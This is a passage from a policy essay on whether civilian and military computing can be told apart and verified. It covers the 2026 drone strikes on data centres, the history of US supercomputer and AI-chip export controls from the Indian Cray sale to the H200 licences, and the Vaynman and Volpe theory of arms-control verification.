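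Oak Ridge also mixes civilian and military computing on one site. Frontier runs open science, including the climate simulation above. Since 2021 the laboratory has also operated two computers, Fawbush and Miller, that produce weather forecasts for the Air Force.

Americans know which of these machines do military work because the laboratories announce it. A foreign analyst who distrusted the announcements would learn little from satellite pictures. El Capitan's size is some evidence of military use, since few civilian projects could justify such a machine, but Frontier is almost as large and mostly serves civilian scientists.

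These pairs are useful evidence that a government can keep civilian and military computing apart when it wants to. They are weaker evidence that a rival could verify the separation, because the machines differ mostly in the rules on who can use them and what they can be connected to.

### Evidence from outside the machine

An observer who cannot tell what a calculation is for by examining it has to rely on other evidence. The customer's identity is usually the best place to start. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that cloud companies already record, for billing, how many hours each customer uses the chips. Some also collect data on power and network traffic.

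In autumn 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands. After the Guardian reported on the project, Microsoft found supporting evidence in its own business records, without reading the customer's files. This suggests that a provider can sometimes identify a military use from accounts and contracts. But Microsoft already knew that its customer was Israel's defence ministry, and it acted only after the Guardian's report.

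A computer's network connections can reveal more about its use than its ownership does. A machine that exchanges data only with a closed military network is very probably doing military work. A machine on the public internet may also do some military work, since it may have one military customer among thousands. Closed networks are common in hospitals and banks too, so a closed network alone does not establish military use.

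Staffing provides similar evidence. If everyone who operates a computer needs a security clearance, the computer is probably used for sensitive work, although the operators may work for a civilian agency.

An inspector can learn more from the source of the data for some jobs than for others. Weather services around the world share their observations, so an air force and a farm ministry may start a forecast from nearly the same measurements. But a useful war game needs details of real ships, bases and supplies, some of which will probably come from secret intelligence. An inspector who could trace the data to an intelligence agency would have strong evidence of the job's purpose without reading all the data.

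Where the results go matters just as much. A forecast sent straight to an air operations centre has a fairly clear purpose, even though the same file may also go to a television station.

Getting any of these clues requires the owner's cooperation, a court order or good spies. Cryptographic proofs of which program a chip ran could replace some of the instruments described above, but they would not show who wanted the results. Exporters faced the same difficulty during the Cold War, when they sold weather computers under guard.

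### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In 2026 armed forces began acting on their own answers to the fourth question. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The outages affected banks, payments and delivery apps.

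Iranian state media said Iran hit the centres to identify their role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The suspicion had some basis, since Fortune (2026) reported that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. But Amazon has data centres in many countries, and Just Security found no public evidence that any armed force was using the ones Iran hit. US rules generally require government data to stay inside the United States or on military bases. When DefenseScoop asked Amazon whether the three sites hosted military work, a spokesperson did not answer directly.

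Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 1 April, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire (News On AIR, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026). In September, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline.

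The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to answer the question first. Just Security explains that an attacker may target a data centre only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Several details of this test bear on what an observer would need to know:

- A contract between the owner and an army is not enough. The army must be using that particular site, or be about to.
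- Past training is not enough either. If the site trained a military model before the war but no longer helps to run or update it, destroying the site brings no definite advantage.
- An attacker in doubt must presume that the site is civilian.

Knowing whether the work was training or inference, and when it took place, can therefore affect whether an attack is lawful. On the evidence Just Security could find, Iran had not shown that it knew either. Bombing a site to find out what it does, as the Iranian statement seemed to describe, is also unlawful.

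Lawyers disagree about how to treat a site that does both civilian and military work. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target once part of it qualifies as one. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must still weigh the harm to the civilian parts. On that view, it would matter whether the attacker could tell which servers were civilian.

Russia made a similar claim against Ukraine. From 23 September, its forces damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, and its defence ministry claimed that the centres processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reports the claim but gives no evidence that would let an outsider check it for each site.

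Ukraine then hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, between 8 and 11 October, and the company confirmed the damage. One of them, in Sasovo, housed two supercomputers that Yandex used to train AI models. It stood on the grounds of a machine-tool plant with links to the defence industry, and Meduza could not establish whether the drones were aimed at the plant or the computers. Kyiv described the strikes as retaliation for Russia's attacks on similar targets (Benson, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026), so they are not clear examples of an attack justified by military use. The strikes also stopped people in dozens of cities from ordering taxis or using banking services (ABC News, *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure*, 2026).

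Owners could make such mistakes less likely by putting military work on separate hardware. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies label or separate military work where they can. (Adam Hickey is a lawyer at Mayer Brown, not the Hickey who wrote *The GPT Dilemma*.) The paper notes that software controls may be all that now separates military from civilian data on the same machines, and that many companies cannot easily change this. Armed forces may not want the work separated, because a separate military data centre would show an enemy where to aim, even though it would make its civilian neighbours safer.

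## How export rules have separated civilian from military computing

Governments were trying to distinguish computers meant for weather forecasting from those meant for weapons design decades before AI data centres existed. An export official has to make this judgement before the sale, knowing how fast the computer is and who wants to buy it, but not what it will be used for a year later.

US export law states its aim in terms of military effect. Congress wanted to restrict goods that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", a passage that the Office of Rep. Meeks quoted when asking for records of recent chip sales. Officials have pursued that aim with three kinds of control:

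- **Item controls** depend on what the product is. For example, any computer above a set speed needs a licence, whoever buys it.
- **End-use controls** depend on what the buyer will do with the product. Even a slow computer may need a licence if the exporter knows that it will help to design a missile.
- **End-user controls** depend on who the buyer is. The US Entity List names organisations that need a licence for products that others can buy freely.

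Item controls are the easiest to enforce, because an official only has to measure the product, but they affect civilian and military buyers alike. End-use controls are meant to separate civilian from military use directly, but they rely on a promise about how the product will be used. End-user controls use the buyer's identity as a guide to purpose, which works as long as armies buy under their own names. Most rules combine these methods, and sales of American supercomputers from the 1980s onwards tested all of them.

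### A weather computer for India

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, so over six of the ten days would have passed before the forecast was ready.

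American officials worried that India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, could use the same machine to design nuclear weapons or break codes. They also worried that the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, might get hold of the technology.

The United States and India could not agree for a year on who would control the computer. The United States wanted Americans to operate it and make surprise inspections, which India said would infringe its sovereignty. Negotiators reached a tentative deal in December 1986, reportedly without either condition.

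India wanted the Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors, but in October 1987 it accepted the single-processor X-MP/14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The weaker model limited the damage if India broke its promise about the computer's use, but probably still allowed forecasting. Even if halving the processors doubled the time for a forecast to ten hours, the result would still have been useful, though the centre would have had less capacity for detail.

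The sale also mattered diplomatically. In a letter to President Reagan that month, released by the National Security Archive (1987), Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi wrote that the supercomputer and the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter that India was developing with American help, had acquired "a special symbolic status".

The Cray computer went to a government weather-forecasting centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, report that the machine stayed under direct US security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to do "urgent calculations" for the Light Combat Aircraft and for surface-to-surface missiles. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reports that Cray cited the episode as evidence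 that its safeguards worked.

This refusal is good evidence that supervision can keep military work off a computer that could easily do it, but the engineers had asked openly. A forecaster who quietly ran a colleague's airflow calculation would have been harder to catch, since weather forecasting and aircraft design both involve solving equations of fluid motion. The refusal also shows how blunt the conditions were, because Washington was helping India to build the aircraft the engineers were working on.

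### What a safeguards plan required

A safeguards plan set out how the seller and the buyer would keep a computer to its approved use. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed these arrangements a decade after the Indian sale. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), officials could require the exporter or the buyer to:

- limit who had access to the computer
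- inspect its logs and outputs
- accept visits, even at short notice, from US officials or the seller's staff, who would review the programs on the machine
- allow remote electronic monitoring

These measures suited a weather centre because it runs a few programs on a regular timetable, so an inspector reading the logs has a good chance of noticing an unfamiliar one. A university computer, with hundreds of users writing their own programs, would be much harder to supervise.

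By 1998 the US government had largely stopped using these powers. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered supervision the exporter's job.

Officials still visited some computers after delivery, but they usually confirmed only that the machine was in the right place, which could detect a resale but not a change of use. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories said it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing, and that the visiting officials had no training in computers. Experts could have checked how a machine was being used by examining its internal data, but this would have been expensive and intrusive. China allowed no visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

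### The Cray that India never received

India also agreed to buy a second Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, at a price of $10 million. Cray built the machine around 1990, but the Bush administration spent two years arguing over how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. The computer stayed on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where Cray used it to test spare parts.

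Meanwhile India spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, widely available processors. Auerbach reported that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy, and that a Param cost $350,000. India could use it for nuclear research without anyone's permission, and had already sold machines to two Russian institutes.

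Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998) describes how each side in Washington used the case. Supporters of trade called it a "horror story" in which the government had lost a sale and created a competitor. Supporters of tighter controls replied that the delay had held back India's nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have needed to build its own computer if it could have bought an equivalent elsewhere.

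The Param was not as good a substitute as its speed suggests. A former Param engineer told Martin and Raghuram that a weather program moved from the Cray had run unreliably on the Param and given inexact results. He worked for Cray's owner by then, and the head of the Param project disputed his account. But India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own supercomputers, was planning to buy a Cray in 1996 for high-speed jobs. This suggests that the American refusal had withheld something useful.

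It is less clear how much the refusal slowed India's weapons programme. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. An Energy Department study completed the next month concluded that personal computers were adequate for the simple designs a new nuclear state was likely to produce. Faster machines were more useful for refining advanced weapons, particularly for a state with good data from earlier tests. The refusal may therefore have delayed India's development of better weapons, but it probably did not determine whether India could build a weapon at all.

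### Weather in Beijing and a secret site in Israel

In January 1993, five days before leaving office, President George H. W. Bush went ahead with plans to sell China a Cray M92. China said it would use the computer only for weather forecasting. TIME reported that the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intelligence agencies and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had objected because the M92 could also simulate nuclear reactions. Some critics feared China would share it with Iran.

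Objectors cited the computer's capabilities, while supporters cited China's promises about how it would use the machine, so both could be right. President Clinton approved the sale that November. The M92 could perform 650 million calculations per second. A single H100 is about 50,000 times as fast at the 64-bit arithmetic used in physics.

An Israeli application raised a different problem, because nobody doubted that the buyer was military. Israel's defence ministry wanted a Cray supercomputer for a secret site, and the US Defense Department was paying for the machine. A Cray official said it would be used to make and break codes. American officials were willing to help an ally with codes but not with nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, and they could not inspect the site to check how the computer was being used.

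Experts from five US agencies voted against the sale of a US supercomputer to Israel in October 1995. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, a Cray official said the machine "was going into a black hole". The US government approved the sale a few months later, without gaining any access to the site. New rules had raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer, so this one no longer needed a security plan.

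### Separate limits for civilian and military buyers

Those new rules took effect in January 1996 and set different speed limits for civilian and military buyers. Officials measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and sorted countries into four groups. The third group had 50 members, including Russia, China, India and Israel. Civilian buyers in these countries could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Buyers involved in military work or weapons of mass destruction needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS upwards.

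This spared many civilian buyers a long wait. The Commerce Department approved 395 computer export licences in 1995 and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sent 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

However, the rules also gave buyers a reason to claim to be civilian, since they could then buy a computer that was more than three times as fast. The seller had to check the claim, despite wanting the sale and having no access to government intelligence. Some officials and companies told GAO that exporters lacked the information to tell military from civilian buyers, particularly in China.

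In February 1997, for example, Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had bought several computers from Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, for the nuclear weapons laboratory known as Chelyabinsk-70. Each ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, above the military limit but below the civilian one. The head of Silicon Graphics said the Russians had told the company that the machines were for "environmental science". They had also used the laboratory's official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics.

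The company could have found out that its customer worked on nuclear weapons. Johnston notes that a 1995 Commerce Department directory listed the institute as a nuclear weapons facility, and that the institute's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. The US government had recently refused to let two other American companies sell computers to the same ministry. The sale became public only because the minister boasted about it.

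According to GAO, 17 computers were sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

Congress reversed part of the reform. From 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group of countries, and officials had ten days to object. The department also had to check every such computer after delivery.

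The speed limits had little military analysis behind them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report, found that officials had not identified how countries of concern might use fast computers for military purposes, or at what speeds, except for nuclear weapons. Nobody in the government could explain why the military limit was 2,000 MTOPS. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study, which predicted that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be too widespread to control. This prediction was a reason not to set the limit lower, but it did not show that any important military use began at 7,000 MTOPS.

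### Limits that followed the market

The limits kept rising:

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1993 | 195 | Which computers counted as supercomputers |
| Late 1993 | 2,000 | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Licences for Russia, China and similar countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same countries, with one limit for all buyers |
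| December 2003 | 190,000 | Licences for all but embargoed countries |

The last figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The limit rose from 195 in 1993 to 28,000 in 2000, doubling about once a year. Officials raised it because ordinary products were getting faster, not because they had learned that faster computers were harmless. By 1993 the old limit already covered office workstations.

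Linking cheap computers together weakened the limits further. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from parts that needed no licence. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, said that a cluster is harder to run than to build. Without a supplier's software, its owners had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A determined state could therefore get plenty of computing power from clusters, though running them took some extra labour.

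In August 2000 the government also dropped the separate civilian and military limits, less than five years after introducing them.

### How the rules measure an AI chip

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China based on their speed. At first a chip needed a licence only if it reached a set level of computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second threshold was meant to catch chips suited to large clusters.

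Nvidia's A100 met both tests, so Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same computing performance but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. DeepSeek pre-trained the model behind R1 on H800s.

A year later BIS dropped the connection test and relied on two other measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

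performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Multiplying by the number of bits stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different number format. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of roughly 15,800.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The density test addresses the clustering problem of the 1990s. Without it, a buyer could import many small, advanced chips, each below the main limit, and link them. Exporters must also notify BIS before shipping a further band of weaker chips.

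| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density | Position for China under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | Licence, normally refused |
| A800 | 5,000 | 6.0 | Licence, normally refused |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | No licence until April 2025 |
| RTX 4090, for games | 5,300 | 8.7 | Notice to BIS |
| RTX 4090 D, for games | 4,700 | 7.7 | No licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the notification band, which starts at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of that density. The rule measured what mattered most for training, so it did not restrict the H20, even though the chip moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100 and is therefore good for inference.

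In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 after all, telling Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Although the chip had not changed, the government reversed the decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### Gaming chips

The same kind of chip that trains AI models also renders computer game graphics. The 2023 rules exempt a chip if its maker did not design or market it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800. An exporter can still send a faster gaming chip to China if it first notifies BIS, which has up to 25 days to object.

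This is the closest the chip rules come to treating a product as civilian, but it depends on the maker's intentions, not the buyer's. Chinese workshops took RTX 4090 gaming cards apart and rebuilt them with cooling suited to servers. Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, made for China, has about 11% fewer processing cores than the original, so the rule did little harm to Chinese gamers. It also left each card useful to an AI developer, although gaming cards are harder to connect in large numbers.

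### Supercomputers and military users

A buyer can avoid the speed limits by assembling a powerful computer from slower parts. Since October 2022, exporters have therefore also needed a licence for many chips and computers below the limits if they know these will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. An H100 performs 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 3,000 of them would reach the 64-bit threshold.

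This is formally an end-use rule, but the use it covers is building a large computer, which a climate centre and a weapons laboratory might both do. The rule has no exception for weather forecasting. A Chinese team that wanted to run a global climate model as detailed as the one run on Frontier would need a licence for the same reason as a team simulating warheads.

A separate rule covers military uses and users in China. It applies to the armed forces, intelligence agencies and national police, and to any other organisation whose work supports military uses. The exporter must apply for a licence if it knows of such a use. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding questions. But the rule still depends on the seller seeing some sign of military use, and a Russian weapons laboratory was able to avoid detection by using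 its official name.

### Why officials stopped trusting Chinese promises

A civilian buyer in China may be honest about its plans and still help the armed forces, because the policy of military-civil fusion encourages it to share technology with them. Xi Jinping has led the commission in charge of the policy since 2017. A national intelligence law passed that year also requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. The government can therefore call on a company for help later, whatever the company has promised.

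In 2015 the United States put China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The university had used American processors to build Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world, and US officials believed that its machines had a role in nuclear weapons work. Civilian scientists also used the machines. China's next record-breaking supercomputer, in 2016, ran on Chinese processors. India had similarly turned to a domestic supercomputer, the Param.

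Researchers at Georgetown University searched public contracts from 2020 and found that the Chinese military had also bought AI chips. They identified 97, nearly all designed by American companies. The military often bought through intermediaries, so the original seller could have believed it was dealing with a civilian firm. Because 97 is a very small number and public contracts leave out secret purchases, the study is better evidence of how the military bought chips than of how many it had.

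In 2020 BIS abolished an exception that had let exporters send some controlled goods to civilian buyers in China without a licence, explaining that civilian and military technology had become too closely integrated. Inspections offered little reassurance, because China's government has to agree to each one and could delay it for months. Since October 2022 BIS has been willing to restrict a company if a government delays an inspection for more than 60 days.

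Military-civil fusion is limited grounds for distrusting a particular company, because the policy shows what Beijing wants companies to do, not what any one of them has done. American AI companies also sell to their country's armed forces. If having a military customer made a company military, few large technology companies in either country would count as civilian. China's refusal of inspections is a stronger reason for distrust, because without inspections an honest buyer has no way to prove its honesty.

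### Chip sales to China in late 2026

By then Washington had partly returned to relying on end-use promises. After the Trump administration agreed to sales of the H200, BIS issued a rule in January 2026 under which officials review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 threshold. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100.

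The rule came with conditions. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* lists a volume cap of 50% of US sales, a ban on military use, and a payment to the US government of up to 25% of revenue. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) adds that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips and that the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers.

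The last condition has the same weakness as the 1996 reform, which required American sellers to judge whether their buyers were civilian. The weakness is greater now because a Chinese company must judge its own customers, and its government may want it to serve the military. The laboratory tests measure only the chip's capabilities, not how it is used.

Records released in November show how officials applied the rule. They appear in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) gives figures for four buyers as of 11 May:

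| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |

All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for nearly a third of the approved chips. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the department added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. Tencent, however, had been on it since January 2025. Alibaba and Tencent deny being military companies.

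The approvals broke no rule, because the Pentagon's list limits what the Pentagon buys and does not ban exports. But the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had reached different conclusions about whether the same companies were military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up the approvals, which would have left less time to investigate buyers.

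Far fewer chips arrived than officials approved. In July the head of BIS told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). One reason was China's own import licences. China gave its first approvals to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of the chips the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

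Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. By 18 November it had stopped shipping the chips and left further sales out of its forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits to buyers in China. A bill that a House committee approved in January would write that ban into law for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

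The government also tightened the rules on renting chips. Since 19 November, data centres abroad have needed a licence for advanced chips if they use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster adds that most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because of the risk of smuggling. Overseas data centres with Chinese customers must identify who uses their machines, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

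This rule applies based on where a customer is headquartered, regardless of what the customer does. A Chinese drug company renting chips in Malaysia needs its provider to have a licence, just as a Chinese missile designer would. In late 2026, a Chinese company could therefore in principle own an H200 after promising not to use it for military purposes, but its nationality could prevent it from renting the same chip abroad.

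### What civilian users paid

Item controls have done the most to limit China's supply of AI chips, but they do not separate civilian from military users. If the army gets priority for scarce chips, hospitals, universities and small companies are likely to be the first to go without. The limits on supercomputers heavily affect climate science, which needs large machines because detailed global models have no small-scale substitute.

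The controls also hurt exporters. In the 1990s the Council on Competitiveness estimated that American companies had lost $640 million in sales and about 12,000 jobs because of the remaining computer controls. The Council was an interested party because it favoured freer trade, and GAO found in 1998 that no American exporter had reported losing a sale to a foreign competitor in the countries that most worried officials. But companies could still have lost sales that the controls blocked and no competitor made.

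Accurate end-user lists burden civilians less, since unlisted buyers can trade normally. But a military buyer can evade the lists by using an unfamiliar name or a front company. The lists also work badly for companies with both civilian and military customers. Refusing to sell chips to Tencent would affect more than a billion people who use its messaging service, while approving the sale would let Tencent decide which of its customers can use the chips.

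Supervised end use came closest to separating civilian from military computing. It let the Indian weather centre produce its forecasts while keeping missile engineers from running their calculations on the computer. In return, India accepted a slower computer, years of negotiation and foreign security in a government building. The restrictions also prevented other civilian scientists from sharing the machine.

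Officials could supervise that centre because it had one computer and a few programs. By contrast, Tencent's approved chips would fill nearly 19,000 eight-chip servers, and a cloud company's customers change what they run every day. Software could check far more logs than American guards could in 1990, but the owner would have to give a foreign government access to those logs.

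## Whether rival states could accept monitoring of their data centres

India let American security staff supervise one weather computer in New Delhi. A monitoring agreement between the United States and China would require much more, because each would have to let the other check its largest data centres, where companies, scientists and sometimes government agencies share the same machines.

Vaynman and Volpe explain the difficulty in terms of integration, meaning how widely a state's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology. Distinguishability affects how closely inspectors have to look to detect cheating, while integration affects how much else they learn in the process.

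### What an inspection gives away

A technology is more integrated if it has many uses and costs little to adopt. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use armoured vehicles widely, for example, but civilians have few uses for them beyond moving valuables.

Suppose two states ban armed drones but allow civilian ones. Inspectors have to visit civilian drone factories to check that none is making weapons. They can also see how quickly a factory could switch to military work in a war, and which parts of it to target for bombing or sabotage. They may also learn trade secrets, such as how a company builds its power systems.

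An agreement is therefore possible only if:

least access that would detect cheating ≤ most access the inspected state would accept

Low distinguishability raises the left side, because inspectors have to look more closely. High integration lowers the right side, because each visit reveals more.

Even forced access may not be enough. After the First World War, the victors imposed intrusive factory inspections on Germany and told the inspectors to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, often on the same machines. The Vaynman and Volpe appendix cites a historian's finding that one firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under cover of railway work.

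### The study of 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies. Some of these changed over time, so the study has 29 episodes. Space technology, for example, counts once for 1957 to 1970 and again for the years since.

They scored each episode high or low on distinguishability and integration, and then looked through the history of treaties and failed talks for signs that problems of detection or disclosure had limited what negotiators could agree. The theory predicts a different outcome for each combination of scores:

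| | Niche technology | Widely used technology |
|---|---|---|
| Uses easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement. 2 episodes, including long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreement possible if inspectors see little. 16 episodes, including warships |
| Uses hard to tell apart | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections. 6 episodes, including nuclear technology | Worst prospects, the "dead zone". 5 episodes, including cyber weapons and space technology from 1970 |

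History mostly fits these predictions. States have limited many widely used weapons without giving inspectors free access. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped battleships without inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship in a shipyard. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe did include inspections of aircraft and armoured vehicles, but restricted when and where they took place.

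In the dead zone, the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing verification system. Among niche technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, states reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles.

The 29 episodes provide less evidence than they appear to, because only two have the best combination of scores and only five have the worst. Scorers who already know how a negotiation ended may also find it hard to judge the technology independently. Vaynman and Volpe treat several episodes, including those on airships and torpedoes, as neutral because the victors in a war imposed the limits on the losers. They don't claim that technology decides the outcome on its own.

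### Nuclear plants and anti-satellite weapons

In 1955 US officials expected that checking civilian nuclear programmes would require "complete access to plants and full operational knowledge". The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 nevertheless attracted wide support. It barred states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, but let those states produce enriched uranium and plutonium if the International Atomic Energy Agency could verify that the use was peaceful.

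Vaynman and Volpe think states could tolerate nuclear inspections because nuclear technology is niche, so inspectors would learn little beyond how quickly a country could build a bomb. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also thought inspections would help prove to Moscow that West Germany had no secret bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

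The treaty is an imperfect precedent for the United States and China. It required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, so neither superpower had to open its own weapons plants to the other. Some scholars also argue that the superpowers coerced many of the states without nuclear weapons into joining.

Anti-satellite weapons are a closer match because two superpowers were trying to restrain each other. Early spacecraft were few, specialised and fairly easy to identify. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but had no provisions for verification, and US officials were content to rely on their own intelligence.

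In the 1970s, space technology became widely used and hard to classify as civilian or military. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could in principle reveal hidden weapons, but that the information inspections disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk".

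The same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in 1979 and one on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, the second with elaborate inspections, so hostility between them can't fully explain why the satellite talks failed. But a government that does not want an agreement can say that it would be impossible to verify, and the Reagan administration had a reason to avoid a ban. It was developing an anti-satellite missile, which it used to destroy a satellite in 1985.

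### Between missile silos and biotechnology

The study's 24 technologies do not include computer chips, but its appendix gives quick scores for some excluded technologies, without case studies to support them. Semiconductors and high-performance computers both score low on distinguishability and high on integration, which would put them in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe add that states have never seriously considered agreements to limit such technologies. They overlook the limits on computer exports that Western governments agreed among themselves during the Cold War. Those limits did not need the Soviet Union's consent, but monitoring inside a rival's data centres would need the consent of that rival.

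They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign of a military purpose is likely to lie deep in a system's code, and states will refuse to show the code because it could reveal how their other weapons and products work. This argument is strongest for algorithms and finished models, since a data centre is easier to observe from outside.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places large AI data centres somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a data centre is large, fixed and visible. Like a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, it can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes how an agreement between the United States and China might work:

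1. Both states agree on a quantity of computation above which a training run must be declared in advance.
2. Each passes laws requiring its laboratories, cloud companies and data centres to keep records that nobody can secretly alter.
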